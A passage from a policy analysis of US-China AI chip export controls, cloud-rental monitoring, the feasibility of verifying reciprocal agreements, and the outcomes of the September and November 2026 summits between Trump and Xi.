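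The H200 licences looked like a test of the first effect, since they replaced a near-ban with conditions on use. But the United States had no good way to check those conditions. Tang and Tran point out that buyers could move chips after import, shell companies could hide the real users, and civilian and military work overlap in China. The United States therefore loosened its controls without being able to verify much, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened them again. The arrangement's failure is weak evidence against a bargain whose conditions could be checked.

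The November rules also restrict chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, and this could encourage smuggling. Cloud providers already measure their customers' use to bill them, and can cut them off at any time. Renting is therefore a limited form of monitored access, and many Chinese companies had accepted it, although some hid their identities behind intermediaries. Tang and Tran warned in February that if cloud access tightened while some chips remained obtainable, companies might buy hardware instead, including on the black market.

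One narrower proposal would apply the strictest checks only to rented frontier-class chips, such as Blackwells, and place fewer restrictions on users of older hardware. Specialists consulted about it thought this "quite doable" for data centres outside the United States, because the conditions could be part of the export licence. This would keep the legal route open for most users and leave smugglers with fewer customers.

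Tang and Tran are less hopeful about how conditions would affect China. They think stricter checks on customers increase a government's fear of espionage and give it another reason to rely on its own chips. Each new condition may then shorten the time in which the United States has influence. This is plausible, but China's drive for self-sufficiency began well before these conditions existed, so the conditions probably speed it up rather than cause it.

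A promise of looser controls also has to be believable. Washington has repeatedly tightened and loosened its rules on chip sales to China since April 2025. In April 2026, before the latest change, Chatham House called the policy inconsistent and warned that it made planning difficult even for America's partners. A government deciding whether to scale back its own chip programme in return for access would want assurance that the access would last, and an export licence that the exporting country can withdraw provides very little.

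### One-sided controls and reciprocal agreements

Under an export control, the seller sets the conditions and learns about the buyer. The buyer gets chips but learns nothing about the seller, so it has no reassurance that its rival is holding back, and the last row of the table doesn't apply. This can still work for a country that needs the chips and isn't competing to build frontier models, but it works less well for a rival with its own fabs. Chatham House adds that when countries each make their own rules, people use the gaps between jurisdictions to get around them.

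A reciprocal agreement would let each side check the other, but each would have reason to think the other was getting the better deal. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies held only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and American companies held most of the rest. Equal rules would therefore place far more American than Chinese computing power under inspection, including the machines that train the world's leading models. China would have fewer chips to declare, but it might fear that a freeze would make America's lead permanent.

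Since inspections would be this sensitive, an agreement might have to begin with subjects that need less inspection. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, or to pool resources for a common purpose, as verifiable today within political limits. They think agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies are not verifiable yet, but might be in five years.

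### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments have begun with these easier subjects. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both sides confirmed this in almost the same terms, though the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

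Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful groundwork, because a verifier can't apply a limit on a model's abilities until both sides accept a test for those abilities. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige either country to test a model or reveal the result.

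Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

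Bessent reported the most specific result, saying afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no such military agreement. Even if both sides understood the agreement the same way, compliance would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they examined, and expect only limited verification even after five years of work. On-chip monitoring of training runs would not help, because a record of how a country trained a model doesn't show who made a military decision with it.

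The published accounts of the two summits contain no commitment to limit training compute, register chips, admit inspectors or install monitoring hardware. The leaders also did not offer to relax chip controls in return for verification. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The incident channel could still give the two governments some practice in exchanging sensitive information, but the government that experiences an incident decides what to report, and the other has no agreed way to check it.
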